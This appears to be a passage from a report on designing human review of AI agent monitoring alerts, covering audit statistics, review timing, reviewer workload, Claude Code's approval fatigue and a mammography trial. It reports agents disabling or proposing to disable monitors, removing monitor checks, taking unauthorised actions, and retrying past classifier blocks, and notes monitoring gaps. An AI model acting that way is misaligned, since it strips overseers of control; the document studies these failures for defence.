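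That result is unusual, since monitors generally do better when they have access to the reasoning. It is a reason to run a second monitor without the reasoning, but not to withhold the reasoning from the first.

Disagreement cannot reveal a problem that both monitors miss. Suppose two monitors each miss 10 per cent of problems and their misses have a correlation of 0.3, as in the earlier example. Of 1,000 problems, both would catch 837, exactly one would catch 126, and neither would catch 37. A disagreement trigger would send the 126 to a person but miss the 37 that neither monitor caught.

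Requiring a person to look whenever two monitors disagree would produce many false alarms. If each monitor independently flags 1 per cent of harmless sessions, they will disagree on about 2 per cent of those sessions, or nearly 200,000 in ten million. This trigger is therefore more practical for high-stakes work, or for cases where two automated investigators still disagree after examining the evidence.

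Amoei and colleagues warn against making agreement the goal, since two reviewers may agree only because both are wrong. A developer trying to reduce the workload could make this mistake by adjusting the monitors until they agree.

### Missing monitoring data

A monitor cannot flag activity if it does not receive the records. In March 2026, METR's David Rein tested part of Anthropic's monitoring for three weeks and found, among other weaknesses, that an error had left calls to subagents unreviewed. A subagent is a helper that an agent starts to do part of its task. Anthropic fixed the error in less than 24 hours, according to Diario TI, but the fix does not show what the subagents did before it.

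A person should therefore investigate missing records, and can use other evidence, such as network logs, to find out what happened during the gap. For high-risk work, this should be in addition to the automatic pause recommended earlier. Most gaps will have an ordinary cause, such as a full disk, so the developer can allow longer gaps before requiring review where an agent has little access. The limit should be much shorter for an agent that can reach sensitive systems, because it could do serious harm in a few minutes.

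### Auditing the cases that monitors cleared

Triggers cover only dangers that someone thought to list. Reading a random sample of cleared cases can reveal others and also gives the developer an estimate of e that does not come from the monitor.

Suppose a share m of cleared cases contain a problem that the monitor missed. The chance that n random cases contain none of these misses is (1 − m)ⁿ. If auditors find no misses, the largest m that remains plausible at the usual 95 per cent confidence level is the one that makes this chance 5 per cent. Solving for it gives

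m ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Showing that the monitor wrongly clears fewer than 1 case in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 cases without a single miss. If the auditors find one miss, the upper bound becomes about 4.7/n, so they would need a sample of about 47,000 to support the same claim.

The developer can put this bound into the decision rule. With the costs in the example and a possible loss of $10 million, review is worthwhile unless e is below about 1 in 35,000, which would take about 106,000 clean cases to establish. If the possible loss is $100,000, e only has to be below about 1 in 350, which would take about 1,060. A moderate audit can therefore justify leaving low-stakes work to software, but rarely high-stakes work.

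The sample has to come from the kind of work in question, because a clean record on failed software tests is weak evidence about stolen credentials. A low miss rate can also leave many problems undetected. One miss in every 10,000 cleared sessions would leave 1,000 problems among ten million.

Random sampling is a poor way to catch a particular rare event. Diario TI reports that Anthropic reviews only a 0.2 per cent sample of some of its traffic, so an isolated incident there has a 1 in 500 chance of review. The incidents in its cybersecurity evaluations occurred in this traffic. Amoei and colleagues propose that reviewers follow specific triggers instead of checking a fixed share of cases, but would still use samples from practice to track how often clinicians and models fail together. A developer likewise needs triggers to find dangerous cases and samples to measure what the triggers and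 monitors miss.

The formula holds only if auditors recognise every miss they read. If they recognise only a share s of misses, the bound becomes 3/(s·n). Auditors who recognise 60 per cent would need 50,000 clean cases instead of 30,000, and for auditors who recognise none, no number of cases would be enough. A developer can estimate s by planting known problems in the sample, but the estimate may be too high for kinds of misconduct that nobody thought to plant.

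When records are too long for people to read in full, auditors who depend on AI summaries may not be independent of the monitors they are checking. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, in which the agents left about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million file fragments. The investigators could not read all of this, so they spent roughly $400,000 on AI analysis, and they finished with doubts about the accuracy of its answers.

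Even an auditor who reads the whole record may be unable to classify it. A LessWrong post on evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability points out that it is often very hard to tell from a model's output or actions whether it did what the evaluators were looking for, and that the shortcuts people use instead cause labelling errors. Auditors should therefore be able to answer "cannot tell". If they cleared 29,970 of 30,000 cases and could not decide on the other 30, as many as 1 in 1,000 of the sampled cases could be misses, and the developer should not report a clean audit.

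### Before, during or after the action

A trigger must also specify when the person looks. In *stop-and-wait*, the approval described earlier, a person must approve the action before it happens. In *review afterwards*, a person reviews the action once it has happened. In *stop-first-then-review*, software halts work already under way and a person decides whether it may resume.

The choice depends on how much of the loss a person could still prevent by the time they look. If that share is r, a review saves e·q·r·L before subtracting its cost. In the original example, a reviewer who spots the mistake before the action can prevent the whole loss, so r is 1 and the net saving is $600 − $170, or $430. Review afterwards avoids the $100 delay and costs only $70. If the later reviewer could still prevent half of the loss, the net saving is $300 − $70, or $230, which is worthwhile but less than approval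 beforehand would save. If the reviewer could prevent only a tenth of the loss, the review saves $60, which is less than it costs. In this example, review afterwards is better than approval beforehand only when r is above five-sixths.

Stop-and-wait therefore suits irreversible actions, changes to monitoring, and release decisions. It works only if the software can recognise the action before it happens, and the delay itself causes harm if the action is urgent.

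Stopping first and reviewing afterward suits harm that builds up over time, such as an agent moving through a computer network. It also makes sense when records are missing. According to Help Net Security, OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. Its rule for critical alerts then gives staff another 30 minutes. If both steps take the full time, the agent can continue for an hour. An automatic pause when the alert arrives would cut that to about 30 minutes, plus the delay of up to 35 seconds described in OpenAI's *Control Room*. The company's September guidelines propose a system that calls a person and pauses the run automatically, but every false alarm then interrupts someone's work.

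Review afterwards is adequate when people can still repair the damage, or when the purpose is to learn about trends. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that OpenAI's March 2026 monitor reviewed activity afterwards. According to the report, the company said that a shorter delay would be more useful for security and might eventually allow checks before an agent acts. Most random audits can also happen afterwards, and so can reviews of new behaviour, unless the behaviour includes something irreversible.

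### Three decisions

**A routine alert.** An agent editing a website fails the same automated test three times, and a monitor flags the repeated attempts as suspicious. An automated investigator traces the failures to a misspelled file name. Suppose this verdict has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, and a wrong verdict would cost at most $5,000. Having a person review the case afterwards would cost $70 and prevent $3 in losses on average. None of the triggers for human review applies, so software can close the case and add it to the pool for random audits.

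If the agent had instead responded to the failures by removing a test that checks whether a monitor is running, a person would have to see the case even if the investigator considered it harmless.

An agent working on a training project proposes disabling a monitor for the weekend because its false alarms keep interrupting the work. The investigator rates the proposal as low risk, but it still has to wait for a person to review it because it would change the monitoring.

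Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that this monitor will be the only thing preventing a $10 million loss over the weekend. A reviewer who rejected 60 per cent of harmful proposals would save $6,000 on average. The project can continue during the review because the monitor stays on. The review would be worthwhile even if the extra false alarms cost $2,000, which would bring its total cost to $2,070.

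The reviewer needs to know which other monitors cover the same work, how long the change would last and what is causing the false alarms. The reviewer might find a way to reduce the interruptions without losing coverage. If no qualified reviewer is available until Monday, the monitor should stay on until then.

**A release decision.** A new model has passed its automated tests, and an automated assessor recommends releasing it. Nobody can reliably estimate e here, but the developer can calculate how small e would have to be to make human review unnecessary. Suppose a bad release would cost $10 billion, human reviewers would stop 60 per cent of bad releases, and the review would cost $50 million, mostly through delay. The break-even value of e is $50 million divided by $6 billion, or 1 in 120.

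To skip the review, the developer would have to be confident that the assessor makes a disastrous mistake in fewer than 1 in 120 releases. By the 3/n formula, that confidence would require about 360 comparable releases without a disaster, far more than any developer has made. The release should therefore wait for people to decide. They should see the model's scores, the failed tests, some full transcripts and the findings of outside assessors.

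### What the developers send to people now

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all describe roles for senior people in decisions about dangerous capabilities, but their public rules for individual alerts depend much more on what a model flags.

OpenAI's 30-minute rule covers all reinforcement learning and evaluations that use tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Help Net Security, OpenAI extended the rule to all use of Astra with tools after concluding in August that the model might have critical cybersecurity capabilities. Automated investigators decide which cases look serious enough to reach the staff, and the rule is strict only after that point. OpenAI's first fix after the October incidents was to have a model block attempts to disable monitoring, but it did not require a person to approve every such change.

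OpenAI has a more formal process for release decisions. Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of internal safety leaders, reviews one report on whether a model has crossed a capability threshold and another on how well the safeguards work. The group can recommend approval, more testing or stronger protections. A model that reaches the "High" threshold needs adequate safeguards before deployment, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. The *Preparedness Framework* lets OpenAI's leaders reject the group's advice, though a board committee oversees their decisions.

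The framework also allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The company promises to announce any such change, check that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still described the framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, but by August it was planning a revision.

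Anthropic relies mainly on reviewing its internal agents' actions afterwards, according to Diario TI's account of the company's August 2026 risk report. The monitoring models are weaker than the models they monitor. Anthropic says they cover most high-risk internal use but publishes no percentage. In October, METR found that human review was running days behind. It also attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to the safeguards. A delay of several days might be tolerable while capabilities remain limited, but it will become harder to defend as the models improve.

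*All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), a comparison posted on LessWrong, says Anthropic's policy called for escalating high-risk cases to its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of the directors. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, so the details may have changed.

The same comparison quotes Google DeepMind's rule that when a model reaches an alert threshold, corporate bodies such as the company's AGI Safety Council must review and approve the response plan. These bodies have authority over the model's future, but they usually will not examine its individual actions.

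Google DeepMind published a plan in June 2026 that treats AI agents as possible insider threats, like employees with access to a company's systems. The plan proposes measuring how much activity the monitors cover, how well they detect problems and how quickly someone responds. A prototype reviewed about a million coding tasks, and the company says most of the events it flagged came from misunderstandings or overeagerness, not hostile intent. This may justify a calmer response to many alerts. But an overeager agent can permanently delete the only copy of a file just as a hostile one can, so the rule for sending irreversible actions to a person should not depend on the agent's intent.

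## What human review costs and how to reduce the cost

Every signal a developer sends to people takes time to read. In an invented example, a company's agents run ten million sessions a day and its monitor raises a false alarm on 0.1 per cent of them. Reading those 10,000 false alarms at ten minutes each would take about 1,667 hours, or 208 eight-hour shifts. If ten of the day's sessions are dangerous and the monitor flags nine of them, fewer than one alert in 1,000 is real.

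The company could add a second model to filter the alerts before people see them. Suppose this filter removes 99 per cent of the false alarms and keeps 90 per cent of the real ones.

| Each day | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms that people read | 10,000 | 100 |
| Time they spend on false alarms | 1,667 hours | 17 hours |
| Real cases that reach people | 9 | 8.1 |
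| Real cases nobody sees | 1 | 1.9 |

The filter saves about 1,650 hours a day, but it also keeps an average of 0.9 more real cases a day from reaching a person. At $50 a review, the figure in the last section's example, reading the extra 9,900 alerts would cost about $495,000 a day. If reviewers recognise 60 per cent of real cases, the company would pay about $917,000 for each additional case they catch. That is worth paying if a typical miss costs $10 million, but not if it costs $100,000.

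This comparison favors the unfiltered system because it assumes the company employs enough people to fill 208 shifts. Three reviewers could read 144 alerts a day. Without the filter, they would see a real case about once every eight days. With it, they could read every alert that reached them, including about eight real cases a day. A team of realistic size would therefore see far more real cases with the filter, even though it discards some.

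Checking what the filter and the monitor discard also takes a lot of time. At ten minutes a case, the audit of 30,000 cleared cases described earlier would take 5,000 hours, or roughly three years of one person's work. The audit of 106,000 cases that would justify leaving $10 million decisions to software would take about 17,700 hours. The company would have to repeat either audit after a major change to the monitor.

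### Alerts that nobody reads

Security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's computers for signs of attack, have had this problem for years. The SANS Institute, which trains security staff, surveys them annually. Security MEA's *24% of Cyber Leaders Cite Visibility Gaps as Top SOC Challenge* reports that the 2026 survey drew 444 responses from practitioners, and that a separate survey covered 69 senior executives. SANS Institute (2026) reported that practitioners described too many unconnected alerts and too little shared context. Among the executives, 24 per cent named poor visibility across the organisation as their biggest barrier, ahead of staff shortages. *SANS 2025 Detection and Response Survey* (Lemon, 2025) found that false alarms remained the leading operational burden.

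Figures on unread alerts need more care because companies that sell automation often pay for the research. SANS Institute's *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (2026), sponsored by the vendor TandemTrace, cites the 2025 SANS survey's finding that two-thirds of teams cannot keep pace with their alerts. A Ponemon Institute survey found that the average organisation received 4,330 alerts a day, had seven people to manage them and investigated 37 per cent. If those seven people did all the investigating by hand in an eight-hour day, they would have about two minutes for each alert they investigated. TechSpective's *Your SOC Is Investigating Less Than Half Its Alerts Every Day* (2026) reports that the Ponemon survey's sponsor, Crogl, sells an AI product for this work.

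The percentages describe other organisations' security tools and are weak evidence of how many alerts an AI developer would leave unread. But they suggest that when a team has too many alerts, most may never be investigated. A team that investigated a random 37 per cent would miss 63 per cent of the real cases, whereas the invented filter misses 10 per cent. Real teams presumably do better than random by starting with the alerts their tools rate as most severe. The severity rating is then acting as a filter, and the team may never have measured what that filter misses.

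### Paying for speed, expertise and privacy

With the filter in place, people have about 108 alerts a day to read, including the real ones, which is 18 hours of work. One reviewer on duty at all times could just about manage, but the alerts would not arrive at convenient intervals. If they arrive at random and each takes a fixed time s to read, the average wait before anyone opens one is

wait = u·s / 2(1 − u)

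where u is the share of the time that the reviewer is busy. Here u is 0.75 and s is ten minutes, so the average wait is 15 minutes. With a second reviewer on duty, it would fall to about a minute, but each of them would be idle for more than 60 per cent of the shift.

Covering one desk for all 168 hours of the week takes about five people, allowing for holidays and illness. Two desks take about ten, though four people could do the same reading if none of it were urgent. A developer that wants a person to respond within minutes is therefore paying mostly for people to be available. Reviewers could spend their idle time on random audits, provided they can drop them when an alert comes in.

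These people also need to understand the work they review. *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) gives the example of a bank whose agents check new customers. When a monitor flags a decision, the reviewer has to decide whether it was defensible or discriminatory, which requires knowledge of banking as well as of alerts. At an AI company, the engineers who run a server are probably best able to judge an agent's use of it, so every hour of review comes out of their other work.

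The bank's records would contain identities and credit histories. A human reviewer needs access to the underlying evidence, but more complete evidence exposes more private information. Srikumar and Nguyen recommend deciding from the start what to log, who can see it and how long to keep it. They also point out that storing and processing every step an agent takes can become impractical. A developer could hide names and account numbers from reviewers by default, but reviewers will sometimes need those details. For example, if the name on the borrowed login is hidden, the reviewer can't tell that the login belonged to a colleague.

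Some records will be distressing to read, such as those in which a user asks an agent for help with violence or abuse. Alert reviewers would see more of this material than people who read sessions at random, because monitors select for it. Suppose one session in 10,000 contains such material but one alert in 20 does. Someone reading 50 random sessions a day would see it about once in 200 working days, while someone reading 50 alerts a day would see it two or three times a day. Alert reviewers therefore need support and the option to move to other work, so a developer has to employ more trained people.

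### Approval fatigue in Claude Code

The largest set of published figures on people approving an agent's actions comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It originally asked users for approval before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93 per cent of these requests, and described *approval fatigue*, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. By August 2026 the approval rate was 97 per cent, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

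An approval rate like this doesn't prove that people have stopped reading. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would refuse only that one and approve 99.9 per cent, while someone who approved everything without looking would approve 100 per cent. A user may also refuse a safe command because they would rather do the job another way.

Users' settings are a better sign of fatigue than how often they reject plans. Sixty-two per cent of users had either used the mode that turns approvals off or told Claude Code to stop asking about a shell command, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with approvals off. Anthropic points out that users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude presents for approval, which suggests that they are willing to say no. But a plan gives people much more to disagree with than a single command, so even an attentive user would reject plans more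 often.

To test whether people notice danger, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company and gave them coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command, which it never ran. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. They refused the dangerous command 143 times (13.6 per cent). Anthropic's classifier, the model that now makes these decisions in *auto mode*, blocked 937 of the same commands (89 per cent).

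The testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5 per cent of those after 50 or more requests. The classifier's rate did not change with session length.

In Anthropic's counts, the testers caught six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, so using both would have raised the share caught from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent. The gain is small because the testers caught very few commands overall. Shared mistakes explain little of it, since the correlation between the testers' misses and the classifier's, calculated from the same counts, is only about 0.09.

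The experiment is good evidence against asking people to approve every command, but weaker evidence about human review in general. The testers were not working on their own code and had nothing to lose if it broke. They also saw a long series of requests, nearly all harmless, whereas a safety reviewer might see a few selected cases with the evidence laid out. Anthropic designed the comparison and sells the product that did better in it. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems customers depend on.

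Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. A seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions where users approved actions themselves, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. This evidence is less persuasive than the experiment, because users chose the mode and may have chosen differently for risky tasks. Both percentages are shares of flagged sessions, so the gap could also partly reflect how readily the safety systems flag each kind of session. A model graded the harm, and the sample included only accounts whose holders had agreed to let Anthropic use their data.

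Making agents wait for approval also delays work. Anthropic says that, among business customers, people who use auto mode produce about 25 per cent more pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared body of code. It does not explain how it ruled out the possibility that more productive teams adopted auto mode sooner, and more pull requests do not necessarily mean more useful software.

### What the automated replacement misses

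Auto mode's two-stage classifier is a real example of the filter trade-off. The first stage gives a quick yes-or-no answer and errs towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage reasons about the same information and can clear the action.

| | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions wrongly blocked (of 10,000) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real unauthorised actions missed (of 52) | 6.6% | 17% |
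| Synthetic data leaks missed (of 1,000) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95 per cent of the false alarms and keeps about 89 per cent of the real unauthorised actions that the first stage caught. These rates are close to those of the hypothetical filter at the start of this section. Anthropic judged this a good trade-off for users who would otherwise have turned approvals off, but possibly worse for anyone who had been checking each action carefully.

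The classifier missed nine of the 52 actions, but with a sample this small, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 per cent. The actions also came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so the sample excludes actions that nobody noticed. If those also tend to be harder for the classifier to catch, the real miss rate is higher.

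In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as authorised by the user. For example, a user might have asked Claude to "clean up" a proposed change without meaning to let it overwrite the code's shared history. The user can say in seconds whether they meant to allow that. It would therefore make sense to use software to find the few dangerous actions and have people confirm only whether they authorised them, rather than check every command for danger.

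### Breast screening in Sweden

The best evidence that software can reduce human review without causing more misses comes from medicine. European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read each screening mammogram, but many countries have too few breast radiologists. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) describes a randomised trial, MASAI, which tested whether AI could decide which images need a second reader.

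The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women in southwest Sweden to one of two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. In the other group, an AI system scored each mammogram's risk from 1 to 10 and was set to give about a tenth of them a 10. Two radiologists read each mammogram that scored 10, and one radiologist read each of the rest. The radiologists could see the score. For scores of 8 to 10, the system also marked suspicious areas, but the radiologists first read the mammogram without the marks.

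Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues reported the cancers found and the workload in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (2025). Gommers, Hernström and colleagues added results from two years of follow-up in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (2026).

| | AI-supported | Two radiologists |
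|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers caught | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

In a trial of AI-supported screening, radiologists did 44.2 per cent less reading and found more cancers. *Interval cancers* are those that doctors diagnose between screenings, or within two years of the last one, after screening failed to detect them. Before the trial, the team decided to accept an interval cancer rate up to 20 per cent higher with AI. The observed rate was 12 per cent lower, with a margin of error from 35 per cent lower to 18 per cent higher. The trial showed that using AI did not lead to many more interval cancers, but it did not establish that AI reduced them.

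MASAI both reduced the number of second readings and gave radiologists the AI's scores and marks, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from each change. It also used one AI system and one make of scanner, and all but one of its 16 radiologists had more than two years' experience in breast imaging. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that none of the analyses measured overdiagnosis (the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm) or deaths from breast cancer.

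In MASAI, software alone never cleared a mammogram, so the trial supports reducing the number of human readers from two to one, but not to none. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that in another trial, ScreenTrustCAD, replacing one of two radiologists with AI was no worse for detecting cancer than using both, within the trial's margin, and that the same was true of AI alone. British researchers are now running a larger trial, with nearly 700,000 women, to examine whether most images need only one specialist, according to NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial*.

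A developer would struggle to run a comparable trial on its safety alerts because it would be hard to establish which cases were real. It would have enough cases. With ten dangerous sessions a day, the invented company would see as many real problems in a month as the control group had detected cancers. In MASAI, laboratory examination of tissue confirmed the cancers that radiologists found, and the follow-up revealed those they had missed. The miss rates in the table depend on those later diagnoses. Developers have no equivalent test for an agent's transcript, and an action that screening missed may never come to light.

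Breast cancer also changes much more slowly than AI agents do. Results from 2021 and 2022 are still useful to a hospital in 2026, but two years of follow-up on a monitor would describe software that the developer had already replaced. The developer can still use part of the method by keeping records of cleared cases and checking them some months later against incidents, complaints and server logs. This would give a minimum number of misses, since it would count only those that left evidence elsewhere.

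### Five ways to spend less

Using fewer, better-chosen triggers usually saves the most. Claude Code lets an agent read files and edit those inside its own project without consulting the classifier, because those edits are easy to inspect and reverse. Srikumar and Nguyen recommend matching monitoring to risk, so an agent that checks loan applications gets more scrutiny than one that summarises meetings. Each exemption weakens coverage, however. An edit inside a project is normally harmless, but in October one of OpenAI's agents removed a monitor by changing the software it was working on. Any exemption for routine edits should therefore exclude the code that controls monitoring.

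A developer can also have people review every alarm from its most serious triggers, without filtering them first. Suppose that irreversible actions and changes to monitoring account for 100 of the 10,000 false alarms and half of the nine real cases. If people read all of these and the filter handles the rest, they will spend about 33 hours a day on false alarms instead of 17. The filter will miss 0.45 real cases a day instead of 0.9, and none of the missed cases will be of the most serious kind. This takes two more shifts a day than filtering everything, while having people read every alarm, which would catch all the cases the filter misses, would take about 206 more.

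Reviewers can batch alerts by apparent cause or by time. If 20 alerts seem to have the same cause, a reviewer can read two and apply the verdict to all of them, which saves 90 per cent of the reading time. But if one of the 20 is a real problem that resembles the others, the reviewer has only a 10 per cent chance of opening it. Batching by time is safer for accuracy but slower. Staff who read alerts every two hours are interrupted less often, but alerts wait an hour on average. Neither method is suitable when an agent may be doing damage in the meantime.

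Reversible holds let an agent work on something else while its action waits for human review. Software can delay an outgoing email for half an hour or move a deleted file to temporary storage, so that a person has time to look at the action while it can still be reversed. If nobody looks in time, the software should cancel the action, because a hold that ends in automatic approval gives no protection when reviewers are busiest.

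Auto mode uses a related method. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer approach, so a false alarm usually leads to another attempt instead of stopping the session. Repeated attempts also give the agent more chances to reach the same harmful result in a way the classifier does not detect. Anthropic limits this risk by returning control to the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

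Better summaries of the evidence can shorten each review. *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022), a study of security analysts' views on their alarms, argued that more interpretable alarms would reduce burnout and improve decisions. If a good summary halved the time for each alert, the 18 hours of daily reading would fall to nine. But if it also reduced the share of real problems that reviewers recognised from 60 to 50 per cent, they would miss another 0.8 cases a day, nearly as many as the filter discards. A developer should therefore test whether reviewers using the summaries recognise planted problems, as well as how quickly they work.

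A summary's omissions matter as much as its contents. Anthropic's classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's own explanations, which might lead it to classify a dangerous action as safe. When Anthropic included the agent's messages and the results of its commands, the classifier did worse on unauthorised actions. Human reviewers might also benefit from first seeing only the user's messages and the agent's commands, perhaps with facts that software can look up, such as whether a file has a backup or a destination is public. Anthropic later strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more of this kind of context, and its miss rate on synthetic attacks fell from 12 to 7 per cent in a test with the AI safety company Apollo Research.

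Rotating reviewers could reduce each person's fatigue and exposure to distressing material. The decline in Anthropic's experiment is a reason to limit how many alerts a person reads in a row, though the experiment did not test whether a break restores attention. Rotation requires more trained people and gives more of them access to private records. It also splits useful knowledge between reviewers, so someone who starts a shift on Tuesday may not recognise a pattern that began on Monday. A handover should therefore include open cases and any alerts that the last reviewer cleared but found odd.
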